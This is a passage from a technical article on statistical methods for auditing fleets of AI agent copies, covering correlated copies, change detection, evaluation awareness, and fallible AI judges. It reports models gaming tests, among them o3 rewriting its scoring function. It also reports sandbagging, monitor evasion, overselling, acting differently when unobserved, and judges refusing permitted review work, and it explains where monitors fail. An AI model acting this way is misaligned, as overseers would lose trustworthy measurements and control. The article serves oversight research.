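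The same framework can test for dependence, with one hypothesis for each pair of copies. The auditor then decides which pairs have correlated records. With 20 copies there are 190 pairs. These tests might reveal a channel between copies that nobody knew about, although yes/no records with few failures would provide little evidence about each pair.

The methods in both papers require a model of the dependence. Chaudhuri and Fellouris, for instance, start from a finite list of joint distributions that the data might follow. Nobody could have written such a list in advance for the agents on OpenAI's message board.

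A wrong model can also be impossible to detect from the data the auditor used to fit it. Bhardwaj and colleagues construct two joint distributions for three agents, with the same success rates and the same correlation between every pair. All three agents succeed together 39% of the time under the first distribution and 33% under the second. The researchers fitted a standard model that implied the first when the second was true. A lower confidence bound that should have been valid 95% of the time was valid in 36% of runs with 250 missions. With 2,000 missions it was valid in 1% of runs, because the additional data narrowed the range around the wrong value.

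### Separate tasks, or one result per task

The simplest remedy is to give each copy its own tasks, drawn at random from the task population the audit covers. In the running example, 20 copies would run about 34 tasks each, with no task appearing twice. Bhardwaj and colleagues found near-independence between different missions, which suggests that using separate tasks removes most of the problem. Even the largest inflation they measured, 15%, would raise a nominal 1% false alarm rate to only about 1.8% under the normal approximation.

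Mustahsan and colleagues derive the same advice from a formula. If an auditor runs n tasks T times each, the variance of the average result is

(variance between tasks) / n + (variance within tasks) / (nT).

For a fixed total number of runs, nT, the second term doesn't change, so the auditor should spread the runs over as many tasks as possible. If tasks differ from each other five times as much as repeated runs of one task do, spreading 400 runs over 100 tasks gives a standard error 68% lower than spreading them over ten.

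Good test tasks can be expensive to write, and the auditor may have to share them among the copies. The unit of analysis should then be the task rather than the session. Let Y be the share of the 20 copies that fail a task. Its expected value is the fleet's average failure rate, however strongly the copies' results are correlated. An auditor who multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(Y − 0.001)

after each task is therefore making a fair bet against a fleet at the tolerable rate, as long as the tasks themselves are independent.

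This slows the test only slightly if the correlation turns out to be zero. With λ = 180, evidence against a fleet at the unacceptable rate accumulates at 0.26 per task, compared with 0.28 for the pooled test. If the copies always fail together, λ = 180 is too aggressive, and the evidence shrinks even when the fleet is bad. In that case, a λ of about 9 accumulates evidence at 0.014 per task, the same rate as for a single copy. An auditor who doesn't know the correlation can split the stake equally between the two values of λ.

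Clearing the fleet takes many more sessions when the copies share tasks. An auditor who can't rule out that the copies fail together has to treat 20 clean results on one task as a single clean result. Excluding a 1% failure rate with 99% confidence then takes at least 459 different tasks without a failure, no matter how many copies run each one. If all 20 copies run every task, that requires 9,180 sessions, compared with about 509 clean sessions for the whole fleet if the copies run separate tasks.

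Neither remedy works for copies that communicate, because a message can link sessions that have nothing else in common. The auditor then has to treat each whole group of connected copies as the unit of analysis, and the 1,200 agents on one message board are closer to one observation than to 1,200. To get more independent observations, the auditor would need several groups with no contact between them.

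The auditor could also cut the connections during the audit. This makes the sessions independent, but p then describes copies that work alone. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a joint project on the message board, and an audit of isolated copies might never have revealed anything like it. If copies will be able to communicate once deployed, the auditor should treat each run of the connected group as one session.

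## What goes wrong when behaviour changes over time or under observation?

The procedures so far assume that a copy's failure rate stays the same throughout the audit and doesn't depend on whether anyone is testing the copy. But a prompt edit or a software update can change the rate partway through, and a model that can tell a test from real work can fail at a different rate during tests.

### A change at session 1,000

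Suppose a copy from the running example fails in 0.1% of its sessions until somebody edits its system prompt at session 1,000, and in 1% afterwards. Wald's two-sided test will usually miss the change, because in about 84% of audits it clears the copy before session 1,000, and once the copy is cleared, nobody reads its sessions.

A one-sided test, which never clears a copy, is still running. By session 1,000, however, its score S has built up to about −6.7, since each good session lowers it by 0.0067 on average. To raise an alarm, S has to climb from there to 4.6 at 0.0141 per session, which takes roughly 800 bad sessions. A test that started fresh at the moment of the change would need about 330. (Overshoot adds about 65 sessions to both figures.)

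In betting terms, the gambler who started with £1 has about a tenth of a penny left when the odds turn favourable. The longer the copy behaves well before it changes, the more the gambler loses. If the change comes at session 10,000, S is near −67 by then, and the alarm takes about 5,100 bad sessions to trigger.

### Restarting the evidence

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published the standard remedy, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart. The auditor tracks the likelihood ratio as before, but resets it to 1 before the next session whenever it has fallen below 1. If L is the factor for the latest session (10 for a failure, 0.991 for a clean session), the running value M follows

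new M = L × max(old M, 1).

Resets prevent past good behaviour from delaying an alarm. With a threshold of 100, the alarm comes about 340 sessions after the change, including overshoot, whether the change happens at session 1,000 or session 100,000. This is slightly faster than a fresh one-sided test without resets, because that test's statistic can fall below its starting point after the change.

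Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, extend the idea to any kind of data for which an e-process exists. One can picture a new gambler arriving at every session with £1 and betting from then on. CUSUM follows the richest gambler. An alternative, the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, adds up everybody's money:

new M = L × (old M + 1).

Whenever the change happens, one gambler arrives at exactly that moment and has lost nothing on the earlier sessions.

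If nothing has changed, no bet is favourable, so the expected value of this total whenever one stops is at most the expected number of sessions up to then. Shin and colleagues call any non-negative process with this property an e-detector. The total isn't an e-process, because each session adds another pound.

### Time between false alarms

Suppose the auditor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α. For a sound copy, the expected value of M at the alarm is at most the expected number of sessions so far, so a false alarm takes at least 1/α sessions on average. This average is called the *average run length*. It replaces the lifetime error rate, which no longer has a useful limit because an auditor who keeps restarting the evidence for ever will eventually see an unlucky run of failures in a sound copy.

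The one-sided test gives a much stronger guarantee than an e-detector. With a threshold of 100, the test has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, whereas an e-detector runs for an average of at least 100 sessions before a false alarm. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure isn't much better than that minimum in the running example. With the same threshold, it raises an alarm after 265 consecutive sessions without a failure, because each session adds a new pound while the existing money shrinks by only 0.9%.

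CUSUM's average run length for yes/no data is far longer here than its guarantee, at about 38,000 sessions with a threshold of 100 and over 300,000 with a threshold of 1,000. The higher threshold delays detection by only about 160 sessions. Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev-Roberts version to anyone who has to rely on the general threshold of 1/α, because at equal thresholds it never raises the alarm later than CUSUM. An auditor who can calculate CUSUM's run length, as is possible with this yes/no data, doesn't need to follow that recommendation.

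Even if a sound copy runs for an average of 38,000 sessions before a false alarm, it has about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 sessions.

The auditor can restore the lifetime limit by giving the gamblers smaller stakes that add up to £1. For example, the gambler who arrives at session j could start with 1/(j(j + 1)) pounds. The combined wealth is then an e-process again, and Ville's inequality applies. But a gambler who arrives late starts with very little, so the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time of the change. The next table compares the methods for a threshold of 100, without overshoot.

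| Method | Limit on false alarms | Bad sessions needed after a change at session 1,000 | After a change at session 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided test without restarts | 1% chance of ever raising one | 800 | 5,100 |
| Restarts with shrinking stakes | 1% chance of ever raising one | 1,310 | 1,640 |
| CUSUM | one per 38,000 sessions on average | 330 | 330 |

Restarting with shrinking stakes is slower than not restarting unless the change comes after about session 2,300. If the auditor expects trouble early or not at all, the plain one-sided test is better.

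### Monitoring the whole fleet

If an auditor runs a separate CUSUM on each of 20 sound copies, with a threshold of 100, some copy will raise a false alarm about once every 1,900 rounds. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but can't provide a familywise guarantee. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* proves that a finite average run length is incompatible with such a guarantee, because a sound fleet is then certain to produce an alarm eventually. An auditor who reports the first alarm from a sound fleet will always be wrong, however long it takes to arrive.

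The paper proposes a compromise called *error over patience*, which divides the error when the auditor stops by the expected length of monitoring. Its simplest procedure flags a copy when its e-detector reaches K/β, where K is the number of copies. The expected number of false flags is then at most β times the expected number of rounds, whatever rule the auditor uses to stop. To keep the expected number of false flags to 0.01 over 10,000 rounds with 20 copies, the auditor needs β = 0.000001 and a threshold of 20 million. A copy that turns bad then produces about 1,200 bad sessions before the auditor flags it.

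A second procedure in the paper limits the false discovery rate and lowers the evidence threshold when several copies look bad together. In a simulation with 100 streams, 400 rounds and a 5% error limit, the threshold was 800,000 for flagging one stream and 80,000 each for flagging ten. With the simulated shift of half a standard deviation, the average evidence reaches these thresholds in about 109 and 90 rounds, respectively. In experiments with fixed change times, this procedure detected more of the changed streams, and did so sooner, than a CUSUM method with the same false discovery limit. Bayesian methods had an advantage when the changes followed the distribution they assumed.

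Neither procedure needs independent copies, provided each bet stays fair given the records of all the copies. The survey *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes stricter methods, which limit the false discovery rate without any allowance for monitoring time. Their thresholds rise as monitoring goes on, so they can be very slow to detect a late change.

### Betting on a change nobody predicted

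CUSUM tests for a change that the auditor has specified in advance, here a rise from 0.1% to 1%. An update might instead change something nobody thought to measure. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a monitor that selects what to bet on as data arrive.

Before each new text or image arrives, a program analyses the earlier ones and proposes a feature that may have become more common. A bet on that feature wins if the new item has more of it than the average item in a calibration set, which the auditor collected before monitoring began. An e-detector of the Shiryaev-Roberts type adds up the winnings. Because the calibration average only estimates normal behaviour, the limit on false alarms becomes exact only as the set grows. In the experiments, sets of 30 items kept the run length close to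 or above its target.

Zhou and colleagues compared monitors that learn with monitors that always measure the same thing, in three settings:

- In restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The fastest learner was a language model that proposed yes/no questions about the reviews, and it was only slightly slower than a monitor that knew the true shift.
- In bird photographs, the share with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, or the share with white crowns from 30% to 95%. An average of two learning monitors was fastest.
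- In clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, the change was a real model update. Monitors that used embeddings (numerical summaries of a text) were faster than the language model's questions, because the update had altered the notes in many ways at once.

Specifying what a fixed monitor should detect didn't always help. One monitor was given a written description of the ambiance shift but was still slow to detect it, because the description translated poorly into a direction in embedding space.

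The scribe example also shows that an alarm does not necessarily mean the model has got worse. Many rheumatologists told the researchers that the update had improved the structure of the notes and removed unnecessary material. This kind of monitor detects changes in output. Someone still has to find out whether the failure rate has changed and whether the model is responsible, because clinicians' habits can also shift the data.

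These changes were also much larger than a rise in failures from 0.1% to 1%. A sound copy that fails in 0.1% of sessions has a 97% chance of producing no failures in a calibration set of 30 sessions. The monitor's estimate of the normal failure rate would then be zero, and a bet on failures could never lose. For rare failures, the auditor still needs to specify a rate in advance, as in CUSUM, or use a much larger calibration set.

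### Auditing one version after another

When the developer announces each update, the auditor can audit each version separately instead of monitoring for a change. But if every version gets its own 1% allowance for false alarms, the chance of at least one false alarm over 50 sound versions is about 40%. The auditor can't use the Bonferroni correction to divide a single allowance equally among the versions, because the series has no planned end.

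*Online control of the familywise error rate* (Tian and Ramdas, 2020) studies such open-ended series. The basic method, alpha-spending, gives test number i a share γ_i of the total allowance, and the shares add up to 1 over the infinite series. One set of simulations in the paper uses γ_i = 6/(π²i²). With a total of 1%, the first version gets 0.61%, the tenth 0.0061% and the fiftieth 0.00024%. The method works no matter how the test results depend on each other.

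Later versions need more sessions to pass, but the number grows slowly. If the auditor spreads the allowance for misses in the same way, a version with no failures passes after 564 sessions if it is the first, 1,073 if it is the tenth and 1,429 if it is the fiftieth.

A refinement called online fallback follows the same reasoning as Holm's procedure and passes a test's share on to later tests whenever the auditor rejects its null hypothesis. In Tian and Ramdas's simulations, this made almost no difference when the false null hypotheses were scattered through the series, but it helped when they were clustered at the start. Another of their methods, ADDIS-Spending, was much more powerful. It benefits from null hypotheses that are true by a wide margin, as when sound versions fail at a rate far below 0.1%. But it requires tests that are independent or depend only on their near neighbours, which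 an auditor who gives every version the same tasks can't assume.

Alternatively, the auditor can limit errors per year instead of over all time. If the developer releases at most 50 versions a year, each can have an error allowance of 0.02%, and a version with no failures passes after 942 sessions. The allowance for false alarms renews every year, so this too limits error only relative to time.

### When old evidence carries over

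Discarding the old sessions after every update seems wasteful if the update changed almost nothing. Whether the auditor can reuse them depends on the claim.

For alarms, the auditor can keep the likelihood ratio running across updates. It remains a fair or unfavourable bet as long as every version has had a failure rate of at most 0.1%. If it reaches 100, the auditor can conclude that at least one version exceeded that rate, but not that the current one does. Similarly, merging evidence across a fleet can show that some copy is bad, but not which one.

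For clearances, old sessions can't help rule out the most important possibility, that the copy was sound and the update made it bad. If the copy was sound before the update, the old sessions are equally probable whether or not the update made it bad. To exclude that possibility at the usual 1% limit, the auditor needs 509 new clean sessions, however long the old record is.

An auditor can do better only by assuming something about updates. Suppose the old version was sound, and at most 5% of updates of this kind raise the failure rate to 1%. After 183 sessions without a failure, the probability that the new version is bad is below 1%. But this probability is an average over updates, and it offers little protection against a particular bad one. An update that does raise the failure rate to 1% still has a 16% chance of passing all 183 sessions.

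The 5% figure also needs evidence. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of updates do harm, a developer would need 59 comparable updates in a row, each shown by an audit to be harmless. Comparing the outputs of the old and new versions may be quicker, but, as the earlier section explained, similar outputs don't guarantee similar failure rates. None of this is possible when updates are unannounced, and Zhou and colleagues note that makers of AI products often don't announce them.

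### When the model recognises a test

The failure rate can also depend on whether the model takes a session for a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the auditor's test sessions. The rate that the audit measures is then

r × (failure rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − r) × (failure rate when it doesn't).

If a model fails in 0.1% of the sessions it recognises as tests and 1% of all others, and it recognises 85% of the tests, its failure rate in the audit is 0.235%. Wald's test passes a copy with that rate 91% of the time. But if the model never mistakes real work for a test, its failure rate in deployment is 1%, and the test was meant to pass a copy with that rate at most 1% of the time.

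More test sessions make this worse, because they narrow the confidence interval around the audited rate. A 99% interval would run from about 0.20% to 0.27% after 100,000 sessions and from about 0.22% to 0.25% after a million. Both intervals are correct for the audited rate, but the true deployed rate lies far outside them. Change detection doesn't help either, because the model's behaviour doesn't change during the audit.

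Several measurements from 2026 suggest that models often recognise when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic reports its safety tests. An investigator with access to the model's internal states reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored it. In 43% of transcripts, the judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

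Cheema points out that the card gives little or no indication of how far the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, an auditor can't correct the failure rate. If all of those 43% of sessions might have been failures in real use, the only safe upper limit on the deployed rate is above 43%.

A model's comments about tests are an even less certain guide. Forkast, a news site, reported in 2026 that in samples from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test 16% of the time, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may mention fewer of the tests it recognises.

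OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes the same ambiguity. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples between a late stage of o3's training and its release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had learned not to write such reasoning down. Earlier, while o3 was learning to solve problems and before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which it mentioned being tested had risen from 2% to 20.6%.

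### Which way the error goes

Models may behave better when they know they are being tested, and a small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 is consistent with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, and the line was tried on only one task. Neither the 34% nor the 7% is a deployed rate, because both come from a staged task.

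OpenAI found that staged tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared test results with comparable decisions in real use, on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests. An auditor who relied on tests like these might reject a model whose failure rate in real use is acceptable.

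Hsu and Arnesen favour the explanation that the models misread what the test was for. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation didn't change its performance significantly. Telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one moved performance substantially, in opposite directions. The swing could reach 74 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, according to SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*.

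This may also explain why a single line had such a large effect on Fable 5.2. From that line, the model could learn both that it was being tested and that the test measured behaviour, which is a strong hint about the objective. OpenAI's alignment researchers call a model *reward-seeking* if it adapts its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards. The audited rate for such a model depends on what it guesses the auditor wants. Two auditors with equally realistic tasks could therefore measure different rates if one task looks like a test of caution and the other like a test of persistence.

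### Staged tests and real traffic

Sampling sessions from real use avoids most of this, because those are the sessions the audit is about. Selena Zhang (2026) did this for the research organisation Transluce in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, using a language model to judge 8,600 coding sessions. She looked for monitor evasion, where an agent weakens checks on its work without permission, and overselling, where an agent claims more success than it has had.

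| Severe cases | Public SWE-chat dataset | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

By the standards of the running example, the first population is clearly unacceptable and the second is tolerable or close to it. The auditor therefore can't apply a rate measured on one group's real traffic to other users without further evidence. Real traffic also makes models hard to compare. Each model in the study had handled a different, non-random set of sessions, and Zhang warns that comparisons between them are unreliable.

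In real use, models seem to reason explicitly about graders or oversight only rarely. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal traffic with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample from ChatGPT. These rates include only reasoning that the models wrote down.

A model may still behave differently when it believes nobody is watching. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model that works with sensitive data and concludes that the service probably doesn't log its actions. If the model is right, no sample of logged sessions can include that behaviour. Suppose 5% of sessions go unlogged, and the model fails in 20% of those and 0.1% of the rest. The overall failure rate is then about 1.1%, but an auditor who reads every log will measure 0.1%.

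Real traffic also can't show how a model would respond to a situation that hasn't arisen yet, such as a chance to copy its own weights. Waiting for one is dangerous because a failure would do its damage before it appeared in the sample. Staged tests can present these situations as often as the auditor likes, but the more extreme a situation is, the more likely the model may be to think it is a test.

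An auditor can use staged tests and real traffic together by measuring how much the model's behaviour differs between them in situations that occur in both, as OpenAI has started to do. The auditor treats the model under test and the model in use as two copies and tests whether they behave alike. Like any such comparison, this needs a lot of data when failures are rare. A small difference on ordinary tasks gives some support to the results of staged tests on similar tasks. The auditor has no real traffic to compare for situations that only a staged test can produce, and so has to assume that the difference is no larger there.

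## How well do these tests work on real AI systems with a fallible judge?

Several research groups have tried sequential tests on AI systems. The first three described here each cover a single system, agent run or model score, so an auditor of 20 copies would still have to add the familywise corrections from earlier sections. These tests also work mainly where failures are common. In the running example failures are rare, and a judge's mistakes can easily outnumber them.

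### Auditing a system through its weakest group

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* gives a procedure for an auditor who picks each test case after seeing the earlier results. Because such an auditor looks for failures, the share of failures in the sample doesn't estimate the system's overall failure rate, so the procedure tests claims about groups of cases. Let q be the lowest acceptable success rate and ε the size of the smallest group that matters, for example 5% of all cases.

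- The *model's null* is that every group making up at least ε of all cases has a success rate of at least q.
- The *auditor's null* is that, within a budget of m cases, the auditor's search will settle on groups with a success rate below q.

The auditor bets against both hypotheses and stops when either bet has multiplied its stake by 1/α. No search can find a bad group if none exists, so the two hypotheses can't both be true, and each bet can use the full error limit. Both are false if a bad group exists but the search never finds it. Rejecting the auditor's null is then correct, because the system passed this particular search. The researchers prove that, in the limit of a large budget, a pass rules out bad groups only if the search is certain to eventually find one when one exists. They also prove that before case m, no valid test has more than an α chance of correctly passing a system,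 because the search might still find a bad group.

The procedure was tested on simulated models answering GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with an error limit of 5%. The adaptive auditor was a program that retrained a group of neural networks after each scored answer and used them to choose questions the model would probably get wrong. The most powerful bet combined two methods from earlier sections, the plug-in estimate and restarts with shrinking stakes. Restarts help because the program bets on the wrong groups while it is still learning. Auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed models with a weakness. An auditor who knew the weak group from the start could detect the weakness in 15 to 25 answers.

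A second experiment used a real system that extracts facts such as housing problems and substance use from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but this ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The researchers set q at 83%. The program wasn't given the categories, but it tended to sample the less accurate ones more often (the rank correlation between accuracy and sampling frequency was −0.84).

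A small number of cases is enough because these failures are common. In a category with a 58% success rate, evidence against a rate of 83% accumulates at 0.172 per case and reaches the 5% threshold after about 17 cases. A one-sided test with the same error limit would need about 210 sessions in the running example.

The procedure could also be applied to a fleet. If 20 copies handle equal shares of the traffic, each copy's sessions are a group of 5%, so the model's null hypothesis includes the claim that no copy is bad. Rejecting this hypothesis would raise a fleet-wide alarm without identifying a copy, and the bad group might contain sessions from several copies, such as all the sessions with chemistry questions.

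### Testing an agent while it works

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies sequential testing within a single session. A second model, the verifier, scores each action an agent takes on a task. The null hypothesis is that the agent will reach a correct answer. After each action, the method estimates how many times more likely the scores so far are in a failed run than in a successful one, and it stops the run if this ratio passes a threshold. Because scores within a run depend on each other, the method learns the ratio for the whole sequence of scores from earlier runs with known outcomes.

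They tested the method on six datasets and three agents. These are the results on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, with a permitted false alarm rate of 40%:

| Method | Failed runs caught | Successful runs stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score alone | 84% | 60% |
| Verifier's score with a calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |
| Likelihood ratio with a calibrated threshold | 78% | 31% |

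On a set of mathematics problems, the method kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. The simpler methods needed more than 98% of the tokens to match that accuracy.

A false alarm rate of 31% may be acceptable when the aim is to save computation, since someone can restart the run, but it is much too high for a verdict on a fleet. The limit on false alarms also applies to each run separately, so an operator with 1,000 successful runs should expect about 310 mistaken stops. In a fleet audit, the method could serve as the judge, and the auditor would have to allow for its errors.

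### What the judge's errors cost

Suppose the judge flags 90% of failures (its *sensitivity*) and wrongly flags 1% of clean sessions (its *false-positive rate*). If the true failure rate is p, the judge flags a share

0.9p + 0.01(1 − p)

of all sessions. That is 1.09% for a fleet at the tolerable rate and 1.89% for one at the unacceptable rate. An auditor who ignored the judge's errors and kept testing 0.1% against 1% would condemn nearly every sound fleet. The auditor should instead run Wald's test on the two flag rates, 1.09% and 1.89%.

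These rates are much harder to tell apart. In 10,000 sessions, the judge typically flags nine real failures and about 100 clean sessions if the fleet is sound, and 90 real failures and 99 clean sessions if it is bad. A flag multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.7 instead of 10, and 68 sessions without a flag cancel it. At the unacceptable rate, the evidence per session falls from 0.0141 to 0.0024, and the expected sample size rises from about 320 sessions to about 1,840.

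This table repeats the calculation for other judges, with error limits of 1% and no allowance for overshoot. It applies to a single copy or to the pooled test.

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Flag rate at p = 0.1% | Flag rate at p = 1% | Expected sessions at p = 0.1% | Expected sessions at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.10% | 1.00% | 670 | 320 |
| 90% | 0% | 0.09% | 0.90% | 740 | 360 |
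| 90% | 0.1% | 0.19% | 1.00% | 910 | 530 |
| 90% | 1% | 1.09% | 1.89% | 2,210 | 1,840 |
| 80% | 5% | 5.08% | 5.75% | 10,300 | 9,900 |

If the judge misses one failure in ten, the audit takes only about a tenth longer. False positives are a bigger problem, because nearly all sessions are clean and the judge could wrongly flag any of them.

### When the auditor is wrong about the judge

If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, the errors only make the audit longer, but a mistaken estimate of those rates can make the verdict wrong. Suppose the auditor assumes a false-positive rate of 1% when it is really 2%. The judge then flags 2.09% of sessions from a sound fleet, which is more than the auditor expects from a bad one. The test classifies the sound fleet as bad in more than 99% of audits, after about 1,300 sessions on average.

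Overestimating the judge's false-positive rate lets bad fleets through. If the true rate is 0.5%, the judge flags 1.4% of sessions from a bad fleet. That is just below the break-even rate of 1.45%, so the fleet passes about two audits in three. Mistakes about sensitivity matter much less. If the judge catches 70% of failures instead of 90%, the chance of missing a bad fleet rises from 1% to about 7%.

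Adding copies doesn't help, because the same judge scores them all. Each copy in a sound fleet has a flag rate of 2.09%, whether there are 20 copies or 20,000. Separate tests with Bonferroni boundaries would wrongly fail the copies one after another, and more sessions would make those wrong verdicts more certain. A check that the copies behave alike would not reveal the error.

Comparisons between copies are safer because the judge's false positives cancel out, apart from random variation. The difference between two copies' flag rates is 0.89 times the difference between their failure rates, so the auditor can find a copy that differs from the rest without knowing the judge's false-positive rate. This only works if the judge has the same error rates on every copy. If it tends to flag harmless chemistry, a sound copy in a chemistry department will look worse than the others. Updating the judge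 during the audit causes a similar problem, because the flag rate can jump even if the copies haven't changed.

### How good AI judges are

Hall and Thompson measured the errors of AI judges on MALT, a set of agent transcripts that METR published after human reviewers had labelled a subset for misbehaviour. The five judges included GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and the much older GPT-5. With the false-positive rate at 5%, the best judges caught nearly all reward hacking, where an agent cheats on the scoring of its task, and about 80% of sandbagging, where an agent hides what it can do. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts.

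Some of the reward hacking was easy to recognise. In one transcript that all the judges flagged, OpenAI's o3 model found that it shared a package library with the program grading it, and rewrote the scoring function so that it would always pass. The sandbagging figure is less informative about real use, because researchers typically produced those cases by instructing a model to sabotage its task and then deleting the instructions from its recorded reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being told to might leave different traces.

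Hall and Thompson conclude that these judges aren't suitable where it is important to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. This is encouraging for fleet audits, which are also concerned with how common misbehaviour is. However, the rarer the misbehaviour, the more precisely the auditor has to know the judge's false-positive rate. In the last row of the table, which uses a judge like theirs, the flag rates of a sound fleet and a bad one differ by less than 0.7 percentage points. If the real false-positive rate were 5.7% instead of 5%, a sound fleet would look like a bad one.

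The number of false alarms per real catch also depends on how common failures are. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the same study, gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches. A judge with 98% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate would produce that ratio if about 3% of sessions were failures. The same judge would raise about five false alarms per real catch if 1% of sessions were failures, and about 51 if 0.1% were.

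Using several judges in sequence can reduce false alarms. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four successive layers of monitoring for the company's internal traffic: activation probes (which look for warning signs in a model's internal calculations), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, and an automated investigation. Humans then respond.

Suppose two judges each have 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, and the second examines only what the first has flagged. If their mistakes are independent, the pair has a sensitivity of 81% and a false-positive rate of 0.25%. Detecting a bad fleet then takes about 890 sessions, compared with about 7,800 for one judge. In practice the reduction will probably be smaller, because the second judge is likely to repeat the first one's false positives, and there would be no reduction if both judges made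 exactly the same mistakes.

OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has red teams try to defeat the system. An auditor can estimate sensitivity from the recorded incidents and simulated attacks, but needs ordinary traffic to estimate the false-positive rate.

### Having a person check the flags

An auditor can remove most of the false-positive problem by having a person read every flagged session and counting only confirmed failures. With the judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of other sessions, the test then has to distinguish a confirmed failure rate of 0.09% from one of 0.9%. The expected sample size for a sound fleet falls from 2,210 sessions to 740, of which the person reads about eight. With the judge that catches 80% and wrongly flags 5%, it falls from 10,300 to about 840, of which the person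 reads about 43.

This is practical because the audit is short. A company that monitored a million sessions with the second judge would have about 50,000 flags to check. Even checking 43 may be a lot of work. Some agents' transcripts run to millions of tokens, and according to Hall and Thompson, METR spent roughly $400,000 in API credits having models analyse the evidence in its investigation.

If the person confirming failures is always right, the limit on false alarms no longer depends on the judge. The rate of confirmed failures can't exceed the actual failure rate, so the auditor can safely set the tolerable confirmed rate at 0.1%, as if the judge caught everything. The limit on misses still depends on the judge's sensitivity. If the judge catches only half of all failures instead of 90%, a fleet that fails in 1% of sessions has about a 20% chance of passing.

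### Calibrating the judge

If a person can't read every flag, the auditor has to estimate the judge's error rates from a sample of sessions that a person has also scored. The sample should be random, because the judge may make more mistakes on some kinds of session than others.

Estimating the judge's false-positive rate precisely takes a large sample. Suppose a person identifies 1,000 clean sessions, and the judge has flagged ten of them. The estimated rate is 1%, but the 99% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 2.1%, which includes rates at which the test would fail nearly every sound fleet and rates at which it would pass most bad ones. With 10,000 clean sessions and 100 flags, the interval narrows to 0.76% to 1.29%.

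The auditor can account for this uncertainty by splitting the 1% error allowance in half. One half covers the chance that the true false-positive rate lies outside the interval, and the other covers the test itself. The auditor then calculates the sound fleet's flag rate from the top of the interval (1.38%) to guard against false alarms, and the bad fleet's from the bottom (1.65%) to guard against misses. These rates are closer together than 1.09% and 1.89%, so the test needs more sessions. If the judge's true false-positive rate is 1%, the test takes about 7,500 sessions for a bad fleet and about 6,700 for a sound one.

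That calculation treats the 90% sensitivity as known, which is optimistic. A random sample of 10,000 sessions from a sound fleet contains only about ten failures. If the judge catches nine of them, its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to nearly 100%. Staged failures provide a larger sample but may be easier to spot than real ones.

This kind of calibration makes little sense for a single audit. A person who can score 10,000 sessions could instead score the 670 or so that Wald's test needs to clear a sound fleet, without using an AI judge. Calibration is worthwhile when the same judge is used for many audits, such as one for every new model version. The auditor then has to assume that the judge's error rates stay the same across versions, although a new version's writing style may change how often the judge errs.

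Sadhuka and colleagues include calibration uncertainty in a similar way, but set the threshold directly from labelled runs. They record the highest value that the likelihood ratio reached in each successful run. They then choose a threshold that at most a share α of all successful runs would exceed, with a probability δ that the calibration sample was misleading. The overall false alarm rate is at most α + δ. The number of labelled successful runs must be at least

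log δ / log(1 − α),

or the method never raises an alarm. For an overall limit of 40%, divided as in their experiments with nine tenths for α and one tenth for δ, eight runs meet this minimum. For a limit of 1%, it is 765.

### Correcting the judge during the audit

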